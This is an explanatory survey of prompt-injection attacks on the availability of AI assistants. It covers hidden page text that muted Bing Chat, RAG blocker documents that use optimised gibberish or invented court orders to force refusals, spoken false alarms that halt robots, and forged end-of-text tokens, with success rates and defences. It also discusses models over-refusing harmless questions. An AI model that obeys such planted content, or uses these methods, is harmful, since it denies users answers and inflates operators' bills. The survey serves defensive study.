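# Denial of service and resource exhaustion through prompt injection

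## How prompt injection can target availability

Prompt injection is text that reaches a language model as data but changes what the model does. It is indirect when it arrives through content the user did not write, such as a web page, a document, an email or the output of a software tool. The best-known injections make an assistant work for the attacker or give away private data. An injection can also make the assistant useless by causing it to refuse, return nothing, repeat the same steps or use far more computation than the task needs. These are availability attacks, which are meant to stop, slow or degrade a service, or to make it too expensive to run, rather than to read or alter data.

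### Context and billing

A language model receives a text, called its context, and continues it. The application assembles a new context for each request. The developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, usually come first, followed by the conversation so far and the user's question. When the question calls for outside material, the application fetches search results, the page open in the browser or passages from a company's files, and adds them to the context. Answering from fetched documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The US standards institute NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that an outsider who can edit one of those sources can write into the context without access to the application.

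The model can't reliably tell the pasted material from the request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database never interprets data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before, whoever wrote it. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model that scores it to approve the application, and the model may comply. Developers can reduce the risk by training models to rank instructions above anything in the data, or by labelling outside text as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody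 will ever eliminate it.

Providers sell access to models by the token, a unit of roughly three quarters of an English word, and generally charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVERTHINK* that providers bill these reasoning tokens as output, although OpenAI and Anthropic do not show them to the end user. The revised version of their paper lists GPT-5.5 Pro, which they count among the most expensive models, at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 4,000 tokens of context, 700 of reasoning and 300 of visible answer costs 51 cents, of which the visible answer accounts for about 8 cents.

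An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, calling tools and reading their results. After each step, the software adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, so the provider bills for the earlier tokens again. If the context starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 a step, the provider bills for 270,000 input tokens over twenty steps, before any discount for repeated input.

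The person asking the question often sees none of this. Kumar and colleagues observe that products such as ChatGPT and Copilot offer free or flat-rate access, and that the company behind the application absorbs the cost of a long answer. A developer who calls a model directly pays for every token. The contract therefore determines who loses money in an attack, and this may not be the person whose question triggered it.

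### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security classifies attacks by the property they damage. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information. Integrity means information, and the behaviour of the system handling it, stay as their owners intend. Availability means legitimate users can use the service when they need it. NIST applies the same scheme to generative AI, but replaces confidentiality with "privacy" and adds a category for coaxing a model into helping with something harmful. It defines an availability attack as one that disrupts "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions.

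Under this scheme, an injection violates integrity if it makes an agent perform the attacker's task instead of the user's or in addition to it. One that makes an email assistant forward private messages to a stranger breaches confidentiality, and one that makes the assistant stop summarising email damages availability. All three could arrive in the same email, and all three depend on the model acting on words it should have treated as data. Every injection therefore involves some loss of integrity, so the scheme is useful only if it classifies injections by what the attacker goes on to achieve.

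### The Bing Chat experiments

The first systematic account came from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and mapped the known categories of cyber threat onto it. Availability was one category among several. The researchers tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar where it read the page the user had open, so they wrote their instructions into invisible comments on web pages stored on their own machine and opened those pages. They tried the following:

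- Time-consuming background tasks. The hidden text told the model to do lengthy work before each answer, without showing it. A short loop of instructions was enough. The model often timed out and answered nothing.
- Muting. Users had reported on Twitter that Bing Chat could not reproduce the special marker that signals the end of a text. Told to begin every sentence with that marker, it often returned a list of links with no words around them.
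- Disabled capabilities. An instruction not to use the search function often worked, "although not consistently". Another version asked for less helpful answers in general.
- Disrupted searches. The model had to swap each character of its search query for a look-alike character, so that the query looked normal on screen and fetched irrelevant pages. Sometimes Bing Chat then made up an answer and cited those pages in support. A variant corrupted the search results instead, by having the model insert invisible characters into them before it answered.

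Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates. They thought measuring them was too complicated for a first study because a chat changes with every turn. They reported only that their prompts, tested on one product in early 2023, often worked on the first attempt. Despite this limited evidence, the availability entries in NIST's taxonomy two years later repeat these demonstrations, including the use of look-alike characters.

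The paper also raised the possibility of combining such an attack with persistence. In a mock application with long-term memory, the researchers got a model to save part of an injection in its notes and act on it again in a later session. That payload only made the model talk like a pirate, but one that stopped the model from responding would carry over to later sessions in the same way, even if the model never read the original page again.

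### Older attacks on worst-case cost

The idea of overloading a computer with a small input is much older than language models. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) exploited the gap between how long a program takes on ordinary data and how long it takes on the worst possible data. One of their targets was the hash table, which programs use for fast lookup. It spreads entries over many buckets, so each bucket normally holds only a few. They computed entries that all landed in the same bucket, so every lookup had to search a long list. Using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, they made a network monitoring system called Bro drop as much as 71 per cent of its traffic after six minutes. They also mention an earlier case that looks more like prompt injection, in which web pages with nested tables made the visitor's browser do a disproportionate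 amount of work to lay them out.

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes inputs designed to make neural networks use as much energy and time as possible for the input's size. There are two main ways to do this with language models. One is to make the input break into more tokens. In the paper's example, the word "Athazagoraphobia" breaks into four tokens, a version with a single typing error into seven, and a string of the same length with slashes between the letters into sixteen. The other is to provoke a longer output, because the model has to run again for each token it writes. A genetic algorithm found such inputs by sending a batch of strings, keeping those that took longest, mixing and mutating them, and repeating. Energy use and delay frequently rose by a factor of 30. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, inputs of 50 characters increased the response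 time from one millisecond to as much as six seconds.

That search takes a lot of effort. Shumailov and colleagues made around 200,000 queries during their Azure work, and *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the search can take prohibitively long, partly because the target gets slower as the search succeeds. Greshake and colleagues thought that instruction-following models had made the search unnecessary, because an attacker could simply ask for something slow.

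Asking a model outright for very long text does not reliably produce it. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 125 plain instructions to count, repeat a word or write an enormous article. Average output stayed below 2,000 tokens because most models either declined or stopped early. The researchers suggest that a model rarely writes more at a stretch than the longest examples in its fine-tuning, the later round of training that adapts it to a use. This limit on reply length does not restrict how many times an agent can call a tool.

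### Four attacks that resemble it

In an availability attack by prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the assistant reads, and an ordinary user sends the request that exposes the assistant to them. Because the attacker doesn't send the request, this attack differs from several other ways of exhausting an AI service.

| Attack | Who sends the request | Who pays | What the attacker must control |
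|---|---|---|---|
| Injection against availability | An ordinary user, or an agent working for one | The user, the application's operator or the model provider, depending on the contract | Some content that the assistant will read |
| Flooding | The attacker, often from many machines | The service under attack | Enough machines or bandwidth to swamp it |
| Expensive prompts | The attacker, through an account | The attacker if the account pays by the token, otherwise the operator or provider | An account and a costly prompt |
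| Stolen API key | The attacker, posing as the customer | The key's owner | The key |
| Poisoned training data | A later user, or the attacker once the model is in service | Whoever pays for running the model | Part of the training data, or the training itself |

Flooding relies on sending a large number of requests, so the usual defence is to limit how many one source may send. That limit does little against a planted document, because the requests come from genuine customers at their normal rate.

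Prompts designed to consume excessive computation are closer to prompt injection, because the load again comes from what a single request makes the model do. They include sponge examples, which the attacker submits. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also studies such prompts, assuming an attacker who can only send prompts and read the replies. The researchers trained a program to write opening phrases after which a model fails to stop. Against Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 64 per cent of attempts produced text at least twice as long as the model's context window. An attacker could try planting such phrases in a web page, but the experiment does not show that they would work there, because each phrase was the whole prompt, with no user's question or surrounding page.

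An API key is a secret string that a provider uses to identify a paying customer. A thief who has one can run up charges without tricking a model, and the owner can stop this by cancelling the key. If the key leaked through prompt injection, the injection was a breach of confidentiality and the spending came afterwards.

Poisoned training data changes the model itself. For less than a dollar, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which contained an extremely long repetitive answer. When later asked to repeat something, the model generated text up to its limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with an average of 489 for a version trained on clean examples. Its answers to ordinary questions stayed as good as before. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) had earlier shown that interference during training can raise a neural network's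 energy use on every input. Researchers also use "poisoning" to describe attacks on the document collection behind a RAG system, but these are injection attacks because the document enters the context when someone asks a question, without changing the model. Deleting the document removes the attack, whereas a poisoned model needs replacing or retraining.

### A correct answer at many times the cost

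Suppose a web page contains a laborious puzzle. An assistant reading the page for a user works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then answers the user's question correctly without mentioning the puzzle. Kumar and colleagues built attacks like this and measured up to a 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens. Because these attacks don't expose or alter any data and don't seem to deny anyone access, they can look more like fraud than denial of service.

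The amplification factor is the resources used under attack divided by those used for the same request without it, and it depends on which resource is measured. In the 51-cent request above, multiplying the 700 reasoning tokens by 46 raises the price to about $9, so the factor is 46 for reasoning tokens and about 18 for money. For the bill to rise fortyfold, the number of reasoning tokens would have to increase by a larger factor, or reasoning would have to make up nearly all of the original cost.

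Long reasoning delays the reply, which reduces availability because NIST's definition includes timely access. It also occupies hardware that other users are waiting for. It can use up the output allowance before the answer begins, in which case, as Kumar and colleagues note, the user may pay for an incomplete or empty response. Higher costs also limit access because an operator's budget is finite. A budget that covers a thousand requests at 51 cents each covers fewer than sixty at $9. Security writers use the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that drive up a usage-based bill, whether or not the service eventually stops.

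The objection still partly holds when the operator is rich and the delay is too short to notice. The only damage is then financial, and whether to call it an availability attack is partly a matter of convention, though an established one. Shumailov and colleagues classed sponge examples as attacks on availability because they consume time and energy, regardless of the quality of the output.

Although the model has done work for a stranger, the attack does not fit NIST's integrity category, which covers only attacks that make a system produce output serving the attacker's objective. Here the output serves the user. Greshake and colleagues faced a similar question about the answers that Bing Chat invented when its searches failed. They classified these answers under availability because they were a by-product of disabling search, not the purpose of the attack.

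### Four effects

Prompt injection attacks on availability have four main effects. With refusal, the assistant declines a question it would otherwise have answered, for instance because someone has added a blocker document to the collection it searches. With silence, the reply is empty or cut short, or a filter withholds it, as with the muted Bing Chat. Looping mostly affects agents, which can repeat steps and tool calls without getting closer to finishing. With inflated reasoning, a planted puzzle, or decoy problem, makes the model reason more than it needs to, though the answer may still be good. Users notice a refusal at once but may never notice inflated reasoning, which shows up only in the bill, if at all. The disrupted searches of 2023 do not fit any of the four well, because the user got a fluent answer with citations even though the search behind it had failed.

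## Content that makes an assistant refuse

Assistants decline questions often enough that one more refusal raises little suspicion. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a question-answering system that left 43 per cent of the questions in one standard test set unanswered even before anyone tampered with it. A refusal also makes no claim that a user could check and find false, which suits someone who wants to suppress an answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the examples of a business owner keeping bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, a person hiding a criminal record, and an employee burying customer complaints.

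### Three routes to a refusal

The simplest way to make an assistant refuse is to plant text that instructs the model to disregard the other documents and reply that it does not know. This works only if the model follows instructions that appear in data.

An attacker can also supply text that contains no instruction but falsely describes the answer as secret, disputed or unavailable, and the model treats this as true. Shafran and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write such a text for a question about where a film was shot. It produced two sentences describing the details as elusive, and the system under attack then stopped answering the question.

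The remaining route is to trigger safety measures with text that makes a harmless question look dangerous or places a dangerous request beside it. The model then declines, as it was trained to. A guardrail, which is a separate filter on the model's input or output, can react the same way. Such filters misfire even without an attacker. In the 2024 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not answer a question about where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question set off its filter for sexual content.

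Anthropic has documented a fixed test string that makes its Claude models return a refusal, so developers can check how their software handles one. An attacker can plant this string in a web page and trigger a refusal when an application passes the page to the model, without having to invent a plausible story or optimise the text. However, the string is specific to Anthropic's models, and an application can search for it and delete it before the model reads the page. The other attacks in this section have no fixed wording to search for.

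### How a blocker document works

Shafran and colleagues design each blocker document to target a single question. They assume an attacker who can add and edit one document but cannot change the others, and who does not know which models the system uses. The attacker can query the system and read its replies, and knows how the victim will word the question. Assuming the attacker knows the wording is reasonable where staff fill in standard questionnaires, but less so for open conversation.

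The system must retrieve the document, and the model must then refuse because of it, even though the other retrieved documents contain the answer. The researchers wrote a separate part of the document for each condition.

Retrieval usually relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system compares the question's numbers with those of every document and puts the closest few documents, here five, into the context. The researchers copied the question to the start of the blocker because nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. The system retrieved more than 97 per cent of the blockers for their intended questions and none for the other test questions.

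They compared three ways of writing the part that causes the refusal:

- Instruction injection, a direct order to ignore the rest and give a set reply.
- A text written by another model, in this case GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers gave it the question and the desired refusal and asked for a passage that would lead from one to the other. Most of these passages relied on false evidence.
- Black-box optimisation, a trial-and-error search that needs only the system's replies.

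The search begins with 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the program picks one position at random and tries 32 replacement tokens there. It puts each version into the collection, asks the question and records the reply. The attacker's own embedding model measures how close each reply is to a chosen refusal, which cites missing information, possible harm or a risk of spreading falsehoods. The program keeps the version whose reply is closest. The search stops after 1,000 rounds, after 100 rounds without a change, or as soon as a reply contains "I don't know". The resulting text is gibberish with no readable instruction, so a defence that looks for instructions has little to detect.

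The search took 160 rounds on average. At 32 trials a round, that is roughly 5,000 queries for a single blocker, each sent after the system has indexed an edited version of the document. An operator watching for repeated queries would have plenty of time to notice. Shafran and colleagues list attackers with fewer queries as future work.

### Results and defences in 2024

The researchers took 100 questions from each of two public collections, Natural Questions (2.6 million Wikipedia documents) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web documents). They tested six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. They counted only questions that the system had answered before the attack, correctly or not. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was an answer, and agreed with a human in over 90 per cent of the cases checked.

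Optimised blockers prevented answers to between 28 and 73 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, collection and target refusal. Instruction injection reached up to 90 per cent and took almost no effort to prepare. It did better on Natural Questions and worse on MS-MARCO. Passages written by GPT-4 Turbo never exceeded 53 per cent, and those written by Claude 3 Opus succeeded half as often.

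A blocker takes the place of one of the five genuine documents the system would otherwise retrieve, so the missing document might have caused the refusals. The researchers tested this by having the system retrieve only four documents and no blocker, and at most 10 per cent of questions went unanswered. They also tried a blocker containing only the question and 50 exclamation marks, with no search for optimised words. It left up to 24 per cent of questions unanswered on one model and none on another. The optimised words therefore caused most of the refusals.

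Optimised blockers did not transfer well between models. One made for a small model worked on a different small model at most 19 per cent of the time, and on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at most 13 per cent of the time. Optimising directly against GPT-4o blocked the answer to one question in ten. These figures describe 2024 systems, which are now old.

Shafran and colleagues also tested several defences:

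| Defence | Effect on optimised blockers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text looks to a language model | Separated them almost completely: average perplexity was 291, against 16 for genuine documents | An attacker could add a preference for natural wording to the search |
| Rewording the question | Success fell to between 2 and 16 per cent | Between 5 and 14 per cent of questions lost their answer without any attack |
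| Rewording every document | Success fell below 10 per cent | Too expensive for large collections, and likely to damage their content |
| Retrieving ten documents instead of five | Success fell from 66 to 51 per cent on one model and from 39 to 26 on another | Longer and more expensive prompts |
| StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart | Success mostly rose, in one case from 25 to 65 per cent | Aimed at readable instructions |
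| SecAlign, which also trains the model away from the injected reply | Success fell to 20 per cent or less | May make the model ignore legitimate instructions |

Rewording the question worked as a defense even though the system still retrieved the blocker document for roughly two thirds to four fifths of the new wordings. The tuned gibberish in the document no longer made the assistant refuse. Rewording should be less effective against an attack that relies on meaning.

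### From one question to many

A blocker written for a single question does little to suppress a whole subject. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) designed a document to be retrieved whenever a question contains a chosen word, such as a brand name. Repeating the word many times did not work, so they took a set of unrelated questions and made a copy of each with the word added. They then altered the document, token by token, to move it closer to the questions with the word and further from those without it. The attacker needs access to the retrieval model, or to one similar enough for the result to carry over.

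The refusal itself required only a plain instruction to say "I don't know". Making the same models insult or threaten the user took long optimisation and succeeded in only 28 to 52 per cent of cases. Chaudhari and colleagues think refusal is easier because these systems already tend to avoid answering when uncertain. Across three brand names and four models, the models refused between 67 and 100 per cent of questions under attack. However, they had refused between 7 and 57 per cent without the attack, and Chaudhari and colleagues, unlike Shafran and colleagues, did not exclude the questions that were already refused. For Gemma 7B and the word "Spotify", the attack raised refusals only from 57 to 67 per cent.

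BadRAG, published by Xue and colleagues the same year, also uses trigger words, but makes the model refuse on safety grounds. According to *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), its planted text includes a prompt meant to activate the model's safety training. Shafran and colleagues describe documents that declare everything in the context to be private information. The trigger can be a group of words. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an attack on questions about Republicans, with triggers such as "Red States" and "Pro-Life". This breadth requires BadRAG to plant enough documents to dominate the search results. Its method had no effect when Shafran and colleagues tried it with a single document.

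MutedRAG, the attack by Suo and colleagues, puts an obviously harmful question into the document, along with an instruction to answer that question instead of the user's. The model then refuses to answer the harmful question. The researchers say the attack exploits "guardrails", meaning the refusals trained into the model itself. The attack still needs the instruction, because the model might otherwise answer the user from the other documents.

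| Attack | What makes the model refuse | Documents needed | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised blocker | Gibberish tuned to produce a refusal | One | One, in a known wording |
| Phantom | An instruction not to answer | One | Any that contain the trigger word |
| BadRAG | A claim that answering would be unsafe or breach privacy | Several | Any that contain one of a group of related words |
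| MutedRAG | A harmful question, with an instruction to turn to it | One for each question, or one for a cluster of similar questions | One, or several in a cluster |

Suo and colleagues say that one MutedRAG text can affect many questions, which their results clearly support for only one of three collections, HotpotQA. With access to the retrieval model, they grouped similar questions and wrote one text for each group. Before they optimised the wording, 785 texts reached 3,724 questions on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. That is nearly five questions per text. On Natural Questions, 1,468 texts reached 1,452 questions, and on MS-MARCO, 2,498 texts reached 1,987. Optimisation extended the texts' reach, but even on the most vulnerable models, the finished texts blocked answers to 56 per cent of the target questions on Natural Questions and 36 per cent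 on MS-MARCO, compared with 95 per cent on HotpotQA.

The simpler version of MutedRAG, which uses one text for each question, made GPT-4 refuse 79 per cent of the HotpotQA questions and about 25 per cent in each of the other two collections. Perplexity filtering detected the attack easily. Rewording the user's question did not help as a defence, and with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA it raised the attack's success rate from 95 to 97 per cent. That fits the explanation above, because rewording the user's harmless question does not make the harmful one any less harmful.

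### Tests on newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive later comparison in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*. They tested earlier attacks and their own, TabooRAG, on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 200 questions from each of the same three collections. Like Shafran and colleagues, they excluded questions that the system failed to answer without an attack.

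TabooRAG plants a document that gives a made-up reason why answering would be wrong. The reason is a risk of physical harm, social bias, or breaking legal or other rules. The document contains no instructions or gibberish. For a harmless question about who somebody is, it might describe a court order that protects the person's identity. The model treats the order as fact and refuses to answer.

One language model writes the document, and the attacker tests it on a private copy of a RAG system before planting it. If the copy's search function ranks the document too low, or its model still answers the question, the writing model receives that feedback and tries again. It also draws on a library of approaches that worked for similar questions, which reduced the average number of attempts per document from 19 to about 7. The attacker never queries the target system, and so avoids sending the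 conspicuous stream of 5,000 questions.

Li and colleagues report the following success rates for GPT-5.2. The figures in brackets are the rates after Prompt-Guard, a small model that detects injected instructions, had screened new documents.

| Attack | Route | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MutedRAG | Harmful question with an instruction | 6% (0%) | 2% (2%) | 5% (3%) |
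| Optimised blocker | Gibberish | 22% (5%) | 20% (5%) | 25% (7%) |
| WDoS | Safety warning with an instruction | 25% (0%) | 9% (1%) | 88% (0%) |
| AuthChain, adapted | False evidence | 26% (22%) | 36% (35%) | 59% (55%) |
| TabooRAG | False evidence of a risk | 76% (73%) | 69% (68%) | 95% (76%) |

WDoS comes from *SafeRAG* (2025), a set of security tests for RAG systems. The attack text calls the other documents distorted and tells the model not to answer. *SafeRAG* found that planted text made systems more likely to refuse, even when they had retrieved the relevant evidence. AuthChain was originally designed to plant a wrong answer, and Li and colleagues adapted it to cause refusals.

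The crude attacks of 2024 and early 2025 have lost most of their effect on GPT-5.2, but the model still follows some planted instructions. WDoS did poorly on two collections largely because the system seldom retrieved the planted document. On Natural Questions, the system retrieved it for 36 per cent of the questions, and 25 per cent ended in a refusal. On HotpotQA, where the system always retrieved it, 88 per cent ended in a refusal. An instruction filter stopped WDoS almost completely but had little effect on false evidence, which contains no instructions to detect.

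Li and colleagues attribute part of TabooRAG's success to realistic details such as invented files, events and dates. When they left these out and used a tool to screen documents for plausibility, overall success on GPT-5.2 fell from 75 to 11 per cent. But only 15 per cent of the documents without these details passed the screening, compared with 96 per cent of the detailed ones. Roughly three quarters of the documents that passed led to a refusal, with or without the details. The details therefore seem to have helped documents pass the screening more than they helped cause refusals, although very few documents without them reached GPT-5.2.

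The researchers got these results by comparing their own attack with rival attacks in collections they controlled, and each document targeted one known question. Shafran and colleagues had asked whether a blocker could contain no instructions and look normal to a reader without another language model writing it. TabooRAG's documents contain no instructions and imitate the style of an encyclopedia or legal text, but a language model writes them, so the question remains open. Shafran and colleagues had also asked about a blocker for a whole class of questions, and TabooRAG does not provide one.

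These numbers also depend on how refusal is defined. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes DEJA, an attack meant to produce evasive replies, which seem to engage with the question but don't answer it. In one set of tests on Llama-2 and Mistral models, it produced evasive replies to more than 85 per cent of questions and open refusals to fewer than 12 per cent. A monitor that counts only open refusals would miss most of the questions left unanswered.

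### A robot that stops when told

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies the same problem with sound instead of documents. A household or warehouse robot may have a microphone and software that transcribes its recordings for the language model that chooses the robot's actions. Someone with a cheap speaker can therefore add words to the model's context. The researchers used ordinary warnings of one to five tokens, such as a command to stop or a report of smoke, in English and Chinese.

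The robot was simulated. Each model received a generated picture of a home, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a bottle, and the transcribed audio. It then chose one of 25 actions, including continuing, stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The four models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

With no defence, the five most effective phrases made the robot stop in 45 to 84 per cent of trials, depending on the model. Commands worked better than descriptions of danger. Claims that could be checked against the camera image, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked, while a report of an overheating motor, which could not be checked that way, worked more often. Two different warnings usually had more effect than the same warning twice. Qwen's stop rate was 90 per cent with different warnings and 46 per cent with a repeated one,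 though for Gemini the gap was under three percentage points. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as coming from independent sources, as a good safety system should, and cannot tell that both came from one speaker.

They compared seven system prompts, one of which was the undefended baseline that trusted the audio. The other six told the model to:

- treat all audio as unreliable;
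- obey only registered voices;
- wait for at least three signals within five seconds;
- look for confirmation in the picture;
- become cautious without stopping;
- reason through a four-step check.

The three-signal rule reduced hard stops from 68 per cent to 9 per cent on average across the models, and general distrust of audio reduced them to 12 per cent. The instruction to obey registered voices reduced them only to 58 per cent, because a model cannot recognise a voice from a transcript.

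When the prompt told them to distrust audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal found no prompt that suppressed false alarms while preserving the response to real ones, because a false alarm and a real one can consist of exactly the same words.

Under the same prompt, Qwen stopped in only 10 per cent of attacks, but in another 88 per cent it spent its turn acknowledging the warning and explaining that it would not act on it, instead of continuing the robot's task. The attack accounted for about 32 percentage points of this 98 per cent total disruption, because Qwen also stalled often under that prompt without an attack.

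### Are safer models easier to silence?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse when it detects signs of harm, so an attacker who can fake those signs can make it refuse. A model that reacts to more signs gives the attacker more ways to trigger a refusal. If this argument holds, developers who make a model more cautious will also make it less available.

Shafran and colleagues found some evidence that safer models are easier to jam. On DecodingTrust, a set of tests for the trustworthiness of language models, Llama-2-7B was the least toxic and most trustworthy overall of the models they compared, and it was also the easiest to jam. But they compared only three models, and one of the published scores was for a modified version of the Mistral model they had attacked. Other safety rankings showed no relationship to resistance to jamming. Training against harmful output also does not explain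 why blockers aimed at an "insufficient information" reply worked nearly as well on Llama-2-7B as those aimed at a safety refusal. The former prevented answers to 58 to 65 per cent of questions, compared with 63 to 72 per cent for the latter.

MutedRAG, which relies on a model's refusal to discuss something plainly harmful, was much less effective against a newer model. Its success rate on HotpotQA was 79 per cent against GPT-4 in tests by Suo and colleagues, but 5 per cent against GPT-5.2 in tests by Li and colleagues, even though advances in safety training should have made the attack more effective. The two teams used different question samples, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The newer model seems better at recognising that the harmful question did not come from the user.

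TabooRAG suggests the opposite. Of the nine models, GPT-5.2 refused most often on two of the three collections and second most often on the other. Documents that Li and colleagues had tested only on the much smaller Llama-3-8B made it refuse in 83 per cent of cases. They attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that different companies train their models to refuse for much the same reasons, so a document that triggers refusals in one model is likely to do so in another. They also cite earlier studies of over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests because of a sensitive word or topic, including one in which religious texts in the context were enough to cause it. GPT-5.2 may rank so high partly because it wrote the attack documents. The study also did not measure how much safety training each model had received.

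Steinberg and Gal came closest to a controlled test, comparing Qwen3-VL with a version whose safety training had been removed by editing its weights. The edited version stopped in 14.5 per cent of attacks and the original in 13.8. If safety training had caused the problem, removing it should have clearly lowered the rate. The researchers conclude that general training in following instructions teaches models to stop when told to. They tested only one model family, and a spoken warning differs from an invented court order, so the result does not rule out a larger role for safety training in TabooRAG.

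The claim that safer models are easier to push into refusing is therefore too broad. A model can apply strict rules to harmful requests and still detect that a request came from a web page, and recent models have become better at detecting this. They remain poor at distinguishing real risks from merely stated ones. More caution does make that weakness more serious, because a cautious model refuses on weaker evidence of danger.

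### When refusing is right

An assistant should ignore some planted content. In MutedRAG, the user asks a harmless question and a document contains a harmful one, so the assistant should set the document aside and answer the user. Similarly, when malware carries alarming text to make an AI analyst refuse to examine it, the analyst should ignore the text and examine the malware.

The invented court order is harder to handle because real ones exist. Suppose four retrieved news stories name a protected witness and a fifth document records a court order forbidding publication of the name. An assistant that followed the majority would expose the witness. An assistant that let the one document override the others would correctly withhold the name, but anyone who could forge an order could then make it refuse. Making the model more or less willing to refuse only trades one error for the other.

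How readily an assistant should refuse depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If a user asks where a film was shot, a wrongful refusal wastes a little time and a wrongful answer does almost no harm, so the assistant should require good evidence before it refuses. If a robot arm is working near a person, an unnecessary stop reduces production slightly, but the person may lose a hand if the robot misses a real warning. It is therefore better for the robot to stop when it hears a shouted warning it can't verify, even though this lets anyone with a speaker stop it.

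Knowing more about where a warning came from could reduce both errors. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the speaker's voice before the words reach the language model, and leaving emergency stops to hardware or a separate classifier, though they tested neither. The equivalent for documents would be to accept a legal restriction only from a source the operator has approved for that purpose. This would not help a system that relies on a single publicly editable website for both facts and restrictions.

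## Content that leaves the reply empty, cut short or blocked

An assistant can fail to answer without stating a refusal. Its reply may be empty, cut short, withheld by a filter or in a form the application can't use, or it may hit a time or token limit before the answer begins. Network and server faults cause the same symptoms every day, so a user who gets no reply has little reason to suspect the page the assistant just read.

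### Tokens that end a reply

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and the software stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end. Developers add a few special tokens like this to the vocabulary to structure a conversation. *Structured Thoughts Automaton* (2023) gives the example of StarCoder, a coding model with three tokens that open the developer's instructions, the user's input and the model's reply, and a fourth that closes each of them.

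If the first token a model generates is the end-of-text marker, the reply is empty. In the hidden text that muted Bing Chat, Greshake and colleagues split this marker into four fragments and had the model join them, so a filter searching the page for the marker would have found nothing.

Current software does not reliably neutralise special tokens in outside content. The tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, can turn the same characters into either one reserved token with a special function or several ordinary word fragments. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers open models that companies run themselves. It reports that vLLM, a common program for running such models, turned markers inside a user's message or a tool result into real reserved tokens. Hugging Face, which distributes open models, offers a setting that breaks these markers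 into fragments, but it covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. For 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, the setting therefore leaves the tokens around tool output intact.

Some hosted services reject any request whose user content contains a reserved marker. This protects the model, but a page containing the marker could make the request fail unless the application removes the marker first.

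Zhan and colleagues measured how well breaking up the markers prevents hijacking. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B called the attacker's tool in 98 per cent of cases when the forged markers were intact and in 40 per cent when the tokenizer broke them up. An attacker who searched for substitute spellings raised the rate back to 92 per cent. These figures don't measure how often muting succeeds, since muting requires the model to write the end token itself. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025) describes one way to cause this, which exploits the tendency of reasoning models to copy from their input. It lists a premature end token separately from false refusals and endless repetition.

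### A break between reasoning and answer

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, writes its reasoning, a special token to end it, and then its answer. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports an accidental discovery. When the researchers pasted the model's earlier reasoning on a maths question back into the prompt, the model often reasoned again and stopped without answering, so software calling it received an empty answer field.

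*Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (Cui, Cai and Wang, 2025) developed this into an attack. Earlier prompts sometimes needed more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning about word problems. The researchers found that plain arithmetic also worked, and they used another model to shorten the text. The shortened subtraction prompts produced an empty answer in 65 per cent of attempts, but shortening made the multiplication and division prompts much less effective.

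They tested the attack text alone, reasoning that a user's short question before it would make little difference. But Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that a 723-token version that worked reliably alone failed when an ordinary question came before it.

Cui and Zuo concluded that the answers were empty because the model never produced an end-of-reasoning token, whereas Cui and colleagues had blamed a token that came too early. Cui and Zuo took the reasoning from a failed reply and asked the model to continue, which produced nothing. When they added the missing token, the model wrote a coherent answer. An operator could presumably rescue an empty reply in the same way, though Cui and Zuo did not test this as a defence.

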